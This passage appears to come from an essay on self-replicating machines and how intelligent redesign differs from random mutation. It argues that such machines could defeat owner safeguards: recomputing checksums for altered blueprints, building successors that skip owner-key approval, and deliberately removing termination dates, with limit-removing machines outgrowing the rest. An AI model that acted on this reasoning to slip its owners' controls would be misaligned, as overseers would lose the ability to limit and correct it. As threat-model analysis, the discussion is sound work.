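An intelligent replicator could protect its blueprint better than an error-correcting code can. If an error in the blueprint widened a pipe but not its fittings, a machine that understood what both were for could work out which measurement was wrong, even if every stored copy contained the same mistake. It could also notice that its checker had begun to approve faulty blueprints. A lineage of such machines might stay unchanged for much longer than one that relied on codes alone.

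But a machine that can repair its blueprint in this way can also redesign it. A mutation occurs without regard to its effects, and selection acts only after the result is built. A designer can predict the effects of a change, reject most bad ideas before building anything and change many parts at once. Brittleness therefore gives little protection against redesign, because an engineer can widen a machine's pipes and all their fittings in a single revision, a combination that chance would almost never produce in one copy.

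Redesign can also spread improvements faster than selection. Selection can take hundreds of generations to spread a small improvement, but machines that exchanged designs could all adopt it in the next generation, or sooner if they could rebuild themselves. This speed is a stronger reason for Ellery and Eiben's ban on transmission than the danger of simple swarming.

The usual protections against copying errors would not stop a machine from deliberately changing its design. A checksum can show that a blueprint differs from the original, but a machine that understood the system could calculate a new checksum for its new design. Owners could have machines accept only blueprints approved with the owners' secret key, but a sufficiently capable machine might build a successor that did not check for approval.

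Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, similarly contrast von Neumann's machines, which could improve only through random changes, with a program that simulates its own operation, evaluates the result and modifies its code accordingly. They also show that no procedure can determine in every case whether a change is an improvement. Existing software agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their changes on tasks that people have chosen.

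A physical machine would likewise have to build and test some of its designs, which would take time and materials. Which designs it kept would depend on how it judged them. If it favored designs that served its owners, it might repair a broken termination date that a mindless machine would ignore, but if it favored designs that copied themselves quickly, it might remove the date on purpose. In a mixed population, machines that removed their limits would outgrow those that restored them, unless the machines with limits could stop the others.
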